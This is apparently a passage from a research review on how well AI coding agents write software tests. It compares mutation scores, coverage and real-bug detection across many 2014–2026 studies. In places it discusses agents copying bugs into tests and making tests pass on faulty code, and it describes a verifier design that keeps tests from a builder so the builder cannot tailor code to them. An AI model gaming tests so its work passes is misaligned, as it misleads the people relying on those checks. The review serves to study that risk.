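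Test quality also depends on which model wrote the tests. In a sample of 233 Quay tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, 10.3% had critical flaws, nearly three times the share among Quay's newer tests. Leith left these older tests out of the main comparison and argues that most earlier studies, which reported worse results, predate a jump in coding ability in late 2025. Leith cites Opus 4.5 as evidence of the jump because in November 2025 it became the first model to pass 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. But Opus 4.5 is in the group with the weaker tests. Either good tests came one model later than good code, or the even older models in that group raised its share of flawed tests. Either way, a reviewer would want to know which model wrote a test suite, and the commit history sometimes records this.

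### Tests in public pull requests

Four studies of public pull requests cover more projects than Leith did, but none measured whether the tests catch faults. Three use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. Leith also searched AIDev and found that it predates Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten TypeScript projects in AIDev with the most AI-written tests. Agents wrote 16.4% of the 2,232 commits that added tests. The share ranged from 1.9% in a large Microsoft project to 100% in a project with five contributors. A typical AI-written test was nearly the same length as a typical human-written one but had two assertions instead of one.

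Yoshimoto and colleagues could measure coverage in only three of the projects. The average AI-written commit raised statement coverage in them by 0.072, 0.030 and 0 points. Human commits did slightly worse in two of the projects, but in the other they raised branch coverage by 0.213 points, compared with 0.006 for the agents. Yoshimoto and colleagues conclude that agents match or exceed people, but with changes this small and only 59 AI-written commits, the data could hardly have shown that agents do worse.

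Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared 179,732 AI-written test files with 24,941 human ones. They analysed the text of the Python tests without running them, and the results were mixed. People wrote slightly more strong assertions, which check for a specific value or error (88.1%, against 85.7% for agents). Agents tried more edge cases, such as zero, empty lists and missing values, averaging 0.61 kinds per file against 0.32. Agents also used more patterns that can make a test flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program. Their files averaged 0.44 such patterns, mainly random values and access to files on disk, against 0.30 in the human files.

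The assertion figures are nearly worthless as a comparison. The analysis found assertions in only 1,730 of the human files, about 7%, because it did not detect plain `assert` statements like those in the tests for `is_safe`. Jhanglani and colleagues say that this invalidates a direct comparison. The edge-case count is a little better, but it misses any value that a test first stores in a variable. On flakiness, they report no results from running the tests, and a test may have a good reason to open a file.

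*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) has better data. It compares 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent, mostly Codex, Copilot or Claude Code, with 95,759 that did not, all from the same 391 Java projects. The pull requests date from January 2025 to April 2026, and 40% of the agent-supported ones are from the last two months, so much of this work came after the jump that Leith describes. However, the paper does not break down its results by model, and some of the pull requests counted as human may contain AI-written code that left no trace.

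Across all projects, agents changed test code in 60.1% of pull requests and people in 59.4%. In a typical project, for changes of the same size, agents did so in 55.0% and people in 45.8%. The gap is smaller in the overall figures because agents do more of their work in projects that test less.

Among tests of equal length with at least one assertion, AI-written ones averaged 2.39 assertions and human ones 2.36. Tests with no visible oracle, which fail only if the program crashes, made up 6.4% of the tests in agent-supported pull requests and 10.6% of those in human ones. Part of that gap may exist only because people more often move their checks into helper functions, where the analysis did not count them.

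In the 95 projects where Milanese and colleagues could measure coverage, tests ran 51.3% of the new program lines in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in human ones. They warn that this doesn't prove the two are equal, since the data fit anything from a disadvantage of 3 percentage points for agents to an advantage of 9. When a pull request contained only tests, the agents' tests covered 11 points less of the classes they ran than human tests did, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

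*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers 4,882 pull requests from AIDev, reports less favourable results for agents' tests but doesn't compare them with human ones. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, when agents changed both code and tests, their test changes raised coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones.

Milanese and colleagues found one consistent difference between agents and people. Agents added new tests more often, but changed or deleted existing tests less often. This matters when an existing test is wrong. If `test_judge_crash` is already in the suite and expects the wrong answer, adding three good tests will not help. Someone has to notice the mistake and correct it.

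### People and agents testing the same programs

A comparison between Extractor and Django partly measures how easy each program is to test. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by removing the human tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and having three coding agents write new ones. The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, all newer than those behind most of Leith's data.

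All three agents killed more mutants on average than the projects' own tests had, but their lead was smaller on larger projects. On projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the human suites, and only Claude was far ahead. Much of Claude's advantage came from writing more tests, typically over seven times as many as people had. Its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of the program each, compared with 8.5 for human tests and 11.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. So 300 tests from one author may cover only as much code as 60 from another.

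This is good evidence for the view, and better than Leith's in one respect, because people and agents wrote tests for the same code. But the human standard was lower. Well over a third of the projects had fewer than 1,000 lines, and few projects that small get as much scrutiny as Django. The programs also already passed their original tests, so an agent that simply recorded what they did would mostly have recorded correct behaviour. It is much less safe to assume that code an agent has just written behaves correctly.

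For single Python classes, *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports mutation scores of 80% to 92% for Claude Opus, depending on the prompt and whether the model reasoned first. The human suites scored 91%. But the human tests ran for 82 classes and Claude's for only 57 to 74, so the comparison leaves out classes for which Claude failed to produce a working suite.

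The most dramatic figure in favour of AI-written tests deserves little weight. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, found that AI-written tests detected 69% of faults in a comparison that included real Python bugs, while existing human tests detected 17.2%. But the model had the bug report and the fix, as Leith points out, while the people who wrote the human tests didn't yet know about the bug.

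### How much parity is worth

Even if recent models do write tests as good as Django's, such tests can still miss many small changes to a program. About half of the mutants survived in Leith's experiments, whoever wrote the tests. Even the whole suites for Extractor and Django's `utils` package missed 280 and 283 of 679 mutants. Some of those mutants may be harmless, and Leith stresses that a mutation score has no validated absolute scale, so nobody can convert these numbers into a share of real bugs missed.

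Recent models also miss many faults when they write tests from a specification. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) prepared detailed specifications for 165 open-source applications and asked agents to write tests from them without seeing the programs. It then planted faults that each broke a single requirement. Tests by Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of the faults, tests by GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and tests by four other models each caught less than 40%.

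The failures were mostly omissions. Opus 5 generally understood what the program should do, since 96.1% of its tests passed on the correct program. In one example, a command had to accept several file names, and the planted fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, whereas Opus 5 tested it with two. The benchmark doesn't show that people would do better, because no human testers took part. Its reference tests catch every planted fault by design, but a coding agent had expanded them from the original projects' tests.

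Equally good tests also don't make two programs equally trustworthy. Leith notes that many of the Django and pandas tests had a separate reviewer and that outside users had found many of the bugs behind them, while Extractor's tests had neither advantage. Leith reasonably credits Claude for matching them without these advantages. But people trust Django largely because many users have reported its problems over many years. A new safety filter with equally good tests would have no such history.

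The experiment with undone bug fixes can only include bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. It will therefore include few silent faults like the one in `is_safe`, so a high score is weak evidence that the tests would catch such faults.

More fundamentally, breaking the code shows whether a test detects a change, and a test can do that even if it expects the wrong answer. Suppose an agent added the error handling to `is_safe` and wrote `test_judge_crash` in the same commit. If Leith undid that commit, the judge's error would no longer be caught and the test would fail, so it would count as effective. The test would also fail if the program were repaired, and that would count as killing a mutant. If its description read "allows the reply when the judge is unavailable", the test would match its description and the rubric would give no reason to mark it down, so by these measures it would be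 as good as most tests in Django.

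## The view that a test must not take its answers from the code it checks

On this view, the most important thing about a test is where its expected result came from. If Claude copied the expected results from the program, someone who holds this view can treat the tests as weak evidence that the program was right to begin with, even while accepting that they detect changes as well as Django's do.

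### Seeing a test fail

Mark Seemann, the programmer who treats test coverage as a minimum standard, made this argument in January 2026. He starts with the old question of how anyone knows that tests work, since tests are code too.

Seemann's answer comes from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the test for a feature before writing the feature. The programmer predicts that the test will fail, because the feature doesn't exist yet, and then runs it. If it passes, something is wrong with the test, which may be comparing a value with itself. He regards this as a small scientific experiment. A failure at this stage is some reason to believe the test is correct, though not proof.

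A model that writes tests for finished code skips the experiment of seeing each test fail first. The tests pass on their first run, but a test that can never fail would pass too. Seemann thinks reviewing the tests only partly solves this, because even a careful review can miss an assertion that is true whatever the program does. People who ask a model for tests because they find testing a chore are also unlikely to read those tests closely.

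Seemann suggests some ways to restore the experiment. A programmer can break the finished program on purpose, check that the test fails, and undo the change. Or a model can work test-first, provided that a person reads each test, watches it fail, and checks that the model didn't alter it while making it pass. Seemann thinks this helps little if the model works too fast for anyone to follow. People could also write the tests themselves and leave the program to the model, but he doubts that many will, because most programmers dislike writing tests.

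The experiment catches tests that check nothing, but it misses tests that expect the wrong answer, such as `test_judge_crash`, because they fail before the function exists, just as good tests do. A better reason to write tests first is that there is no program yet to copy the expected result from. The author has to get it from somewhere else, usually the requirement, and so may notice when the program departs from it.

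### What models copy from faulty code

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a model copying a bug. It comes from Apache Commons Lang, a Java library whose method `StringUtils.equals` compares two pieces of text. Java has several types for text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the method should treat two texts as equal if they contain the same characters, whatever their types. One faulty version used `String`'s `equals` method, which returns true only if the other text is also a `String`. As a result, it treated the `String` "abc" as different from a `StringBuilder` holding "abc".

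Zhao and colleagues showed the corrected and the faulty version to the same model, with the same instructions. It wrote these checks:

```java
// from the corrected version
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// from the faulty version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Each check passes on the version the model saw. The second uses an input that triggers the bug but records the wrong answer as correct, so it will fail once somebody fixes the method.

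In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how often faulty code misleads models by having 11 models write tests for 470 short programming tasks. The models saw a description of the task, a correct program, a faulty program, or the description with one of the programs. The table averages results across the three benchmarks the tasks came from. A test is correct if it passes on the correct program. The last column gives the share of faulty programs that at least one correct test caught.

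| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description and correct program | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Correct program only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Description and faulty program | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Faulty program only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

When models were given a faulty program along with the description, the share of correct tests they wrote fell from 72% to 47%. Given only the faulty program, they still caught 42% of the faults, so they weren't simply copying it. This is presumably because a function's name and general shape often reveal what it is meant to do. Adding a description raised that figure to 63%, which makes it an easy partial remedy.

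The effect on real software is less certain. Huang and colleagues tried 993 tasks based on real bugs, but the models wrote so few correct tests that only 41 tasks were usable. Tests written from the corrected code caught 13.5% of those bugs, and tests written from the faulty code caught 7.1%. These figures count only suites in which every test was correct. When each correct test was counted separately, the rates were closer, at 35.3% and 31.0%. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

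When the code came from elsewhere, the models' test accuracy was 17.1 percentage points lower if they saw a faulty program instead of a correct one. The difference was 8.5 points when a model had written the code itself, which counts against the idea that a model is worst at checking its own work.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, ran a similar comparison with five newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote ten programs for each task, and the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, so the faults were subtle. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and asking the model to reason step by step made no difference. Tests written before any code detected 25%, so independence from the code helps but is far from sufficient to catch such faults.

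Many test-writing tools add to the problem by repairing or discarding any test that fails on the current program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured the effect. The researchers planted small faults in 145 pull requests to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests, with up to six turns to make each one pass on the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, and so enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

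The design partly explains the lopsided ratio. A test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault, so only the tests the model had failed to make pass in time could do so. But an agent told to get every test passing works in much the same way.

The researchers also followed the bad tests through later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end of the history. Nearly all the rest stopped enforcing it because somebody had rewritten the faulty lines, not because anything had detected the fault.

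Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, found models making the opposite mistake. Eight models wrote tests for small Java and Python programs, and the researchers kept only the programs for which every test passed. They then changed one line so that the program behaved differently, and asked a fresh session of the model, which had not seen the original, to write tests for the new version. On average, the share of tests that passed fell from 100% to 66.5%. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, 99% passed on the original program.

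In one example, the original program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the altered version ignored the last string. Given ten distinct strings, the altered version returned 9, but the test GPT-5.2 wrote expected 10.

Haroon and colleagues treat the altered program as the new standard, so they count this as a failure to read the code. But if the change had been an accident, the test that expected 10 would have found the bug. The model got its answer from outside the code, as this view recommends, but the source was probably a memory of similar programs, which nobody had checked against what this program was for. Some of the drop also comes from confusion. Harmless edits, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty branch, cut the pass rate to 79% even though the right answers had not changed.

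These studies are consistent with each other if models rely partly on the code and partly on what similar programs usually do. Knowing what similar programs do helps with counting strings, which appears often in training data. It isn't fully dependable even for common tasks, since comparing two texts is just as common and the model still copied the bug in `StringUtils.equals`. Safety tools often depend on local decisions, such as whether to show a reply that the filter couldn't score. If nobody has written the decision down, a model has little except the code to base a test on.

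### Mocks and shared assumptions

A test with a mock also depends on its author's beliefs about other components. Suppose a monitor queries a logging service for the commands an AI agent has run. The author thinks the service returns all of them, but it returns only the first 100. In the tests, a mock returns three commands, the monitor flags the dangerous one, and the tests pass. In use, the monitor never receives the 101st command. The tests don't catch this because the author built the same mistaken belief into both the monitor and the mock.

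Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that passing a mocked test guarantees success in use only if the mock matches the real component. An accurate mock can become wrong when the component changes. Hora and Robbes examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained settings files for coding agents. Agents authored or co-authored 48,563 of the commits. Of these, 23% added or changed tests, compared with 13% of the other commits. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

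The study detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in names in the code, and a manual check of 100 cases found 94 correct. It found that agents use mocks more often, but it didn't examine whether any mock misrepresented the real component, so it doesn't show how much harm this does. Agents may have had good reasons for the extra mocks, for example if they worked more often on code that calls outside services. Some of the other commits probably contain unlabelled AI-written code, which would blur the comparison.

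Hora and Robbes recommend that projects put guidance on mocking in the settings files that agents read. That could reduce needless mocks, but when a mock is needed, an agent that misunderstands the logging service will still write a misleading one.

### A separate verifier

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a fuller separation between writing a program and testing it. One agent, the builder, writes the program and its own tests. Another, the verifier, produces the evidence for releasing the program. A person first approves a "Verification Contract", a list of what the verifier must demonstrate. One item might be that no user can ever retrieve another user's documents.

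The verifier first writes tests from the specification and function names, without seeing the code. These tests are then frozen. Next, the verifier gets read-only access to the code and adds more tests, some aimed at mutants that survived the earlier ones. If a test fails, the builder receives an example of the wrong behaviour but never the test itself, so it can't tailor the program to the test. The verifier doesn't repair anything, because Sion and April expect that doing so would give it the builder's interest in a pass. Finally, a person decides whether to release the program, using a report that also lists what nobody has checked.

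Sion and April tested the separation of builder and verifier in a study whose main hypotheses they registered in advance. They did not test the contract or the report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services five times each. One service handled documents and payments, one handled room bookings, and one handled equipment loans. Sion and April then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught.

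| Who wrote the tests | What the author worked from | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% |
| Claude in a fresh session | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Claude in a fresh session | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Claude in a fresh session | Specification first, code afterwards | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh session | Specification first, code afterwards | 85.1% |

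The full procedure with Claude did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties. One difference concerned retried payments, which the service was supposed to recognise by a key that belonged to the user. In the faulty version, the key belonged to the login session. The builder had programmed the key correctly every time but never tested it. On the equipment-loans service, all the Claude versions caught the same 14 of 15 faults, so the whole advantage came from the other two services.

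These results support the view less directly than they seem to. All of the builder's programs were correct, so its tests could not have copied errors from the code. The tests just didn't cover some things that the programs did correctly. A verifier that saw the code from the start also caught slightly more faults than one that never saw it. The benefit seems to have come mostly from a fresh look. If the builder's code had been wrong, seeing it might well have hurt the verifier's results, as it did in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues.

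Starting without the code did help the verifier notice gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty payment key is valid. Claude asked about the empty key in all five runs of the full procedure and in three of the five runs with the specification alone. The builder never asked, and neither did the verifier that had the code from the start. This may be because working code already does something with an empty key, so the question looks settled.

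Independent tests can also reject correct programs. The full procedure would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Most of the false failures came from the researchers' harness, which called every test function without arguments and so recorded a common kind of valid test as a failure. The builder exposed this defect by disputing the complaints it received. With those tests run properly, the procedure still blocked 8 of the 15 programs, although fewer than 1% of its tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to block a release, so someone has to examine each failure before accepting it.

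### Tests from outside the project

Sometimes independent tests already exist. The html5lib project maintains a shared collection of more than 9,000 tests for programs that parse HTML, the language of web pages. Emil Stenström used it to guide the coding agents that wrote JustHTML, a parser in Python, and Willison then had an agent translate that parser into JavaScript using the same tests. The people who wrote the tests had never seen either parser, so they couldn't have copied its mistakes. HTML has a detailed public standard and many parsers that need the same tests, but a company's filter or monitor usually has neither.

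A company can write its own tests and hide them from the agents. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a three-person team that neither writes nor reviews code by hand. StrongDM's software manages users' permissions across services such as Slack and Google Drive. To check what its agents produce, the team writes scenarios, which describe something a user would do from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the codebase, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some of their data to test a model on examples it hasn't seen. A language model helps to judge the results, and the team measures what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user.

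StrongDM's agents also built working imitations of the outside services, mainly from their public documentation. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these imitations and try failures that would be dangerous on the real services. The imitations are in effect very large mocks, and they will be wrong wherever the documentation is wrong. But their behaviour comes from the companies that run the services, which is better than a guess by whoever wrote the program.

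This account relies on StrongDM's own description and a demonstration that Willison saw in October 2025. It gives no figures on how many bugs the scenarios catch or miss. Using a language model to judge the runs also moves part of the oracle problem into that model, which may misunderstand a scenario in the same way as the agents that wrote the code.

Small teams can get some independence more simply. When someone reports a bug, one person writes a test from the report and checks that it fails on the current program, and another person writes the fix. If they disagree about the right result, they have to discuss it, whereas a single author can quietly change the expected value until the test passes. An agent can take either role, as long as whoever writes the fix can't edit the test.

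### When separate authors make the same mistake

All these arrangements assume that a second author is unlikely to repeat the first author's errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, who didn't communicate, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have by chance, most often in a few geometric calculations. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *N-Version Programming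 with Coding Agents*.

The result matters for testing because the programmer and the test writer are also two readers of one specification. If a sentence misleads both of them in the same way, the code will pass the test despite the mistake.

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 trial cases. Of the next million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 would have. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

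Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. A second author can be worth having even if the two aren't fully independent.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit when they tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. With five programs voting, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but the models still share many errors.

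Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on benchmark questions and found more agreement between accurate models than between inaccurate ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Benchmark questions differ greatly from software tests, so the exact figure may not carry over. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that using models from two vendors is weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping data. In the study by Sion and April, switching the verifier from Claude to GPT-5.5 lowered the number of faults caught. However, they tried only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at the task.

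The objection therefore reduces the value of separate authors but doesn't remove it. A second author can catch a slip in the code, and may catch a misreading of the specification that isn't too easy to make. But as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, mixing models doesn't help if the specification is wrong. It may not help if the specification is incomplete, either. The specification for Sion and April's documents service didn't settle whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, and no verifier from either company flagged the omission.

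## Whether more tests, more coverage or a higher mutation score mean more bugs found

Nobody knows how many undiscovered bugs a program has, so the share its tests would catch can't be measured directly. People use test counts, coverage and mutation scores instead. Researchers have been checking these measures against real bugs since the 1990s, mostly with human-written tests, and have reached quite different conclusions.

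### Human-written tests

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. It used the developers' own tests to build 480 pairs of test suites. The suites in each pair differed by a single test, which the developers had added or strengthened to expose one of the bugs. The suite with the new or stronger test catches one more real bug, so if mutants are good stand-ins for real bugs, it should also kill more mutants.

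It did so for 73% of the bugs. The mutation score rose in 75% of the pairs, while statement coverage rose in only 46%. Where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score still rose in 59% of the pairs, so it can detect improvements in what the tests check that coverage misses. But when coverage was unchanged, the extra test killed only two more mutants on average, which would hardly change a percentage calculated over thousands of mutants.

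For the remaining 95 bugs, the better suite killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues attribute 32 of these cases to gaps in the mutation tools, which could be extended, for example, to swap two arguments of the same type. The other 63 bugs, 17% of the total, were unlike anything an obvious mutation rule would produce. Even a perfect mutation score is therefore weak evidence that a suite would catch such bugs.

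Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, reached a less favourable conclusion about coverage. They made 31,000 smaller test suites for five large Java programs by drawing tests at random from each program's own suite. They made 1,000 suites of each size, starting at 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 for programs that had enough tests. They then compared each suite's coverage with the mutants it killed.

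Correlations run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Researchers in this field usually call anything below 0.4 weak and anything above 0.7 strong. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was 0.80 to 0.85 across suites of all sizes. Among suites with the same number of tests, it was essentially zero.

A suite of 300 tests drawn from a large collection will almost certainly run more lines, kill more mutants and find more bugs than a suite of 10. Coverage and bugs found therefore rise together across suites of mixed sizes, even if coverage doesn't help predict bugs found once the test count is known. Comparing suites of equal size removes this effect.

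When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size, the strength of the correlation depended on how they scored the suites. The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite kills, while the normalised score counts only the mutants in code that the suite runs. Suppose a program has 100 mutants. Suite A runs the code that contains 50 of them and kills 40, while suite B reaches 60 and kills 42. Suite B has the higher raw score (42% against 40%), but suite A has the higher normalised score (80% against 70%). At equal size, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the raw score and a weak one with the normalised score, which means that suites with higher coverage checked more code but didn't check it much more thoroughly.

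The results also varied by program. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation with the raw score was 0.94 across test suites of all sizes and remained between 0.46 and 0.85 among suites of equal size. Inozemtseva and Holmes advise developers to use coverage to find under-tested parts of a program and not to treat it as a target.

It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a short summary of the paper for programmers, concludes that more tests find more bugs, and that the number of tests is the main predictor of how many they find. If that also held for AI-written tests, a badge showing a high test count would be some evidence that the tests find bugs.

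The 2014 coverage study used only mutants. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) used about 300 real bugs in C and Java programs, and combined the developers' tests with many generated by conventional tools. Across random suites of different sizes, most correlations between a suite's mutation score and whether it found the bug were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

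Papadakis and colleagues still recommend mutation testing. Among suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores found the bug more often than randomly chosen suites did. The average improvement was 11% for the Java bugs and 46% for the C bugs, counting only bugs with a statistically significant difference (about 60% of the Java bugs and nearly all of the C ones). They also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved much like the real bug. The other mutants add noise to the score, which helps explain why it correlates so weakly with bug detection even though the method is useful.

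### The dispute over suite size

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that drawing random test suites of equal size is misleading. Just and Holmes, from the two 2014 studies, were coauthors.

Part of their objection is that nobody writes tests this way. Programmers add a test to try a new feature, expose a bug or reach a branch that no test has run, and these additions determine the size of the suite. If a programmer raises coverage by adding tests, and those tests find bugs, holding the number of tests fixed removes part of the benefit of aiming for coverage.

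The rest of the objection is that when nearly every test suite finds a bug, there is little variation for the mutation score to predict. For one bug in the Closure compiler, Chen and colleagues had a pool of 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect the bug. A random suite with 10% of the tests leaves out any one of those 23 with probability 0.9, so it leaves out all of them with probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%. The other 91% of suites find the bug. Chen and colleagues calculate that the correlation between mutation score and bug detection could then be at most 0.56, even if the underlying relationship were perfect, and they observed 0.31. With 20% of the tests in each suite, more than 99% of suites find the bug, and the observed correlation was only 0.12. For suites of mixed sizes up to 20%, it was 0.70.

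This shows that a weak correlation at equal size can be an artefact, but not that the true relationship is strong. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real Java bugs. They built suites from the developers' tests, adding a test only if it raised coverage or, in another version, only if it killed a new mutant. Both kinds of suite found more bugs than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants until coverage reached its maximum. After that, adding tests that killed more mutants worked best.

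Coverage and mutation scores can therefore help somebody decide which test to add next, but judging a finished suite is a different task. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) notes that researchers usually compare many suites for one program, while practitioners seldom have more than one suite to evaluate. The study instead compared suites across many open-source projects, and found that the share of statements run was the best predictor of mutants killed. Chen and colleagues describe this correlation as strong. It gives some reason to trust a project with high coverage over one with low coverage, though the faults were again only mutants.

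### AI-written tests

Zhao and colleagues, whose study supplied the `StringUtils` example, repeated the 2014 and 2018 comparisons with AI-written tests. They used 318 Java methods from 17 open-source projects, each with a real bug and the developers' fix. Eleven models wrote the tests, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite for the faulty version of every method and one for the corrected version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests, or about 12 tests per suite. A suite counted as finding the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

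Most of the results are for suites that the models wrote from the corrected code, which amounts to regression testing of a correct program.

Zhao and colleagues compared the suites in three ways:

- **Pooled.** They drew 100 methods at random, each with a suite by any of the models, and calculated the group's average coverage, its average mutation score and the share of bugs found. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked whether groups with higher coverage also found more bugs.
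- **Within a model.** They did the same using suites from one model at a time.
- **Between models.** They reduced each of the 13 settings to a single point, such as GPT-4.1's average coverage and the share of bugs that its tests found. They then checked whether the models with higher coverage were also the ones that found more bugs.

The table shows the main correlations. "Mutation score" here means the raw score, the share of all of a method's mutants that the tests killed.

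| What Zhao and colleagues correlated | Pooled | Within a model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests and mutation score | 0.03 | weak | 0.19, not significant |
| Number of tests and real bugs found | weak | weak | about 0.4, not significant |
| Branch coverage and mutation score | 0.38 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Branch coverage and real bugs found | 0.39 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.86 |
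| Mutation score and real bugs found | 0.48 | weak | 0.86 |
| Coverage and real bugs found, tests written from faulty code | weak | weak | weak |

The number of tests was almost useless as a guide to quality. If one AI-written suite has 20 tests and another, for a different method, has 8, the counts are very little help in judging which is better. Extra tests can still help, and adding one to a suite can't reduce the number of mutants the suite kills. This is compatible with the comparison by Pasternak and colleagues, in which Claude owed much of its lead to writing more tests, because those suites were for the same programs and differed enormously in size.

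Branch coverage and mutation score were both good guides to which models' tests found more bugs. Someone choosing a model to write regression tests could reasonably pick the one whose tests have the highest average branch coverage. Suite size doesn't explain the result, since the correlation between branch coverage and bugs found was still 0.86 when Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to 10 tests, and 0.68 when they cut them to three.

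However, the two figures of 0.86 are the highest of several. The correlation between the share of statements run and bugs found was 0.62. The correlation for branch coverage fell to 0.54 when Zhao and colleagues added up all the branches instead of averaging over methods, which gave long methods more weight. With only 13 data points, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.96.

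The within-model results are closer to what a reviewer needs to know. Each group is a random set of methods, so one group has higher average coverage than another only if it happens to contain better-covered methods. The weak correlation therefore means that, for any given model, the tests were hardly more likely to catch bugs in methods with better coverage. The statistical objection by Chen and colleagues applies here to some extent, since finding a bug is a yes-or-no result, which limits how high the correlation can go. But the limit would be nearly 0.6 even if the tests caught only one bug in ten, and most of the correlations were below 0.2.

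### Why the new results differ from the old ones

Zhao and colleagues think suite size had so little effect in their study mainly because of where the suites came from. In the older studies, researchers drew tests from a pool for a whole project. Each test checked a different part of the program, so larger suites checked more. In the new study, a model wrote each suite for a single method and determined how many tests to include. Complicated methods got more tests because they needed more, so a larger suite didn't necessarily check its method any better than a small suite checked a simple one.

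They also point to how each kind of test is produced. People often write tests from an idea of what the program should do, whereas conventional generators try to maximise coverage or the number of mutants killed. A language model takes both the test inputs and the expected results from the prompt and the code it sees. The older studies also didn't separate differences between test writers from differences within one writer's work, and in the new data almost all of the useful signal comes from differences between writers.

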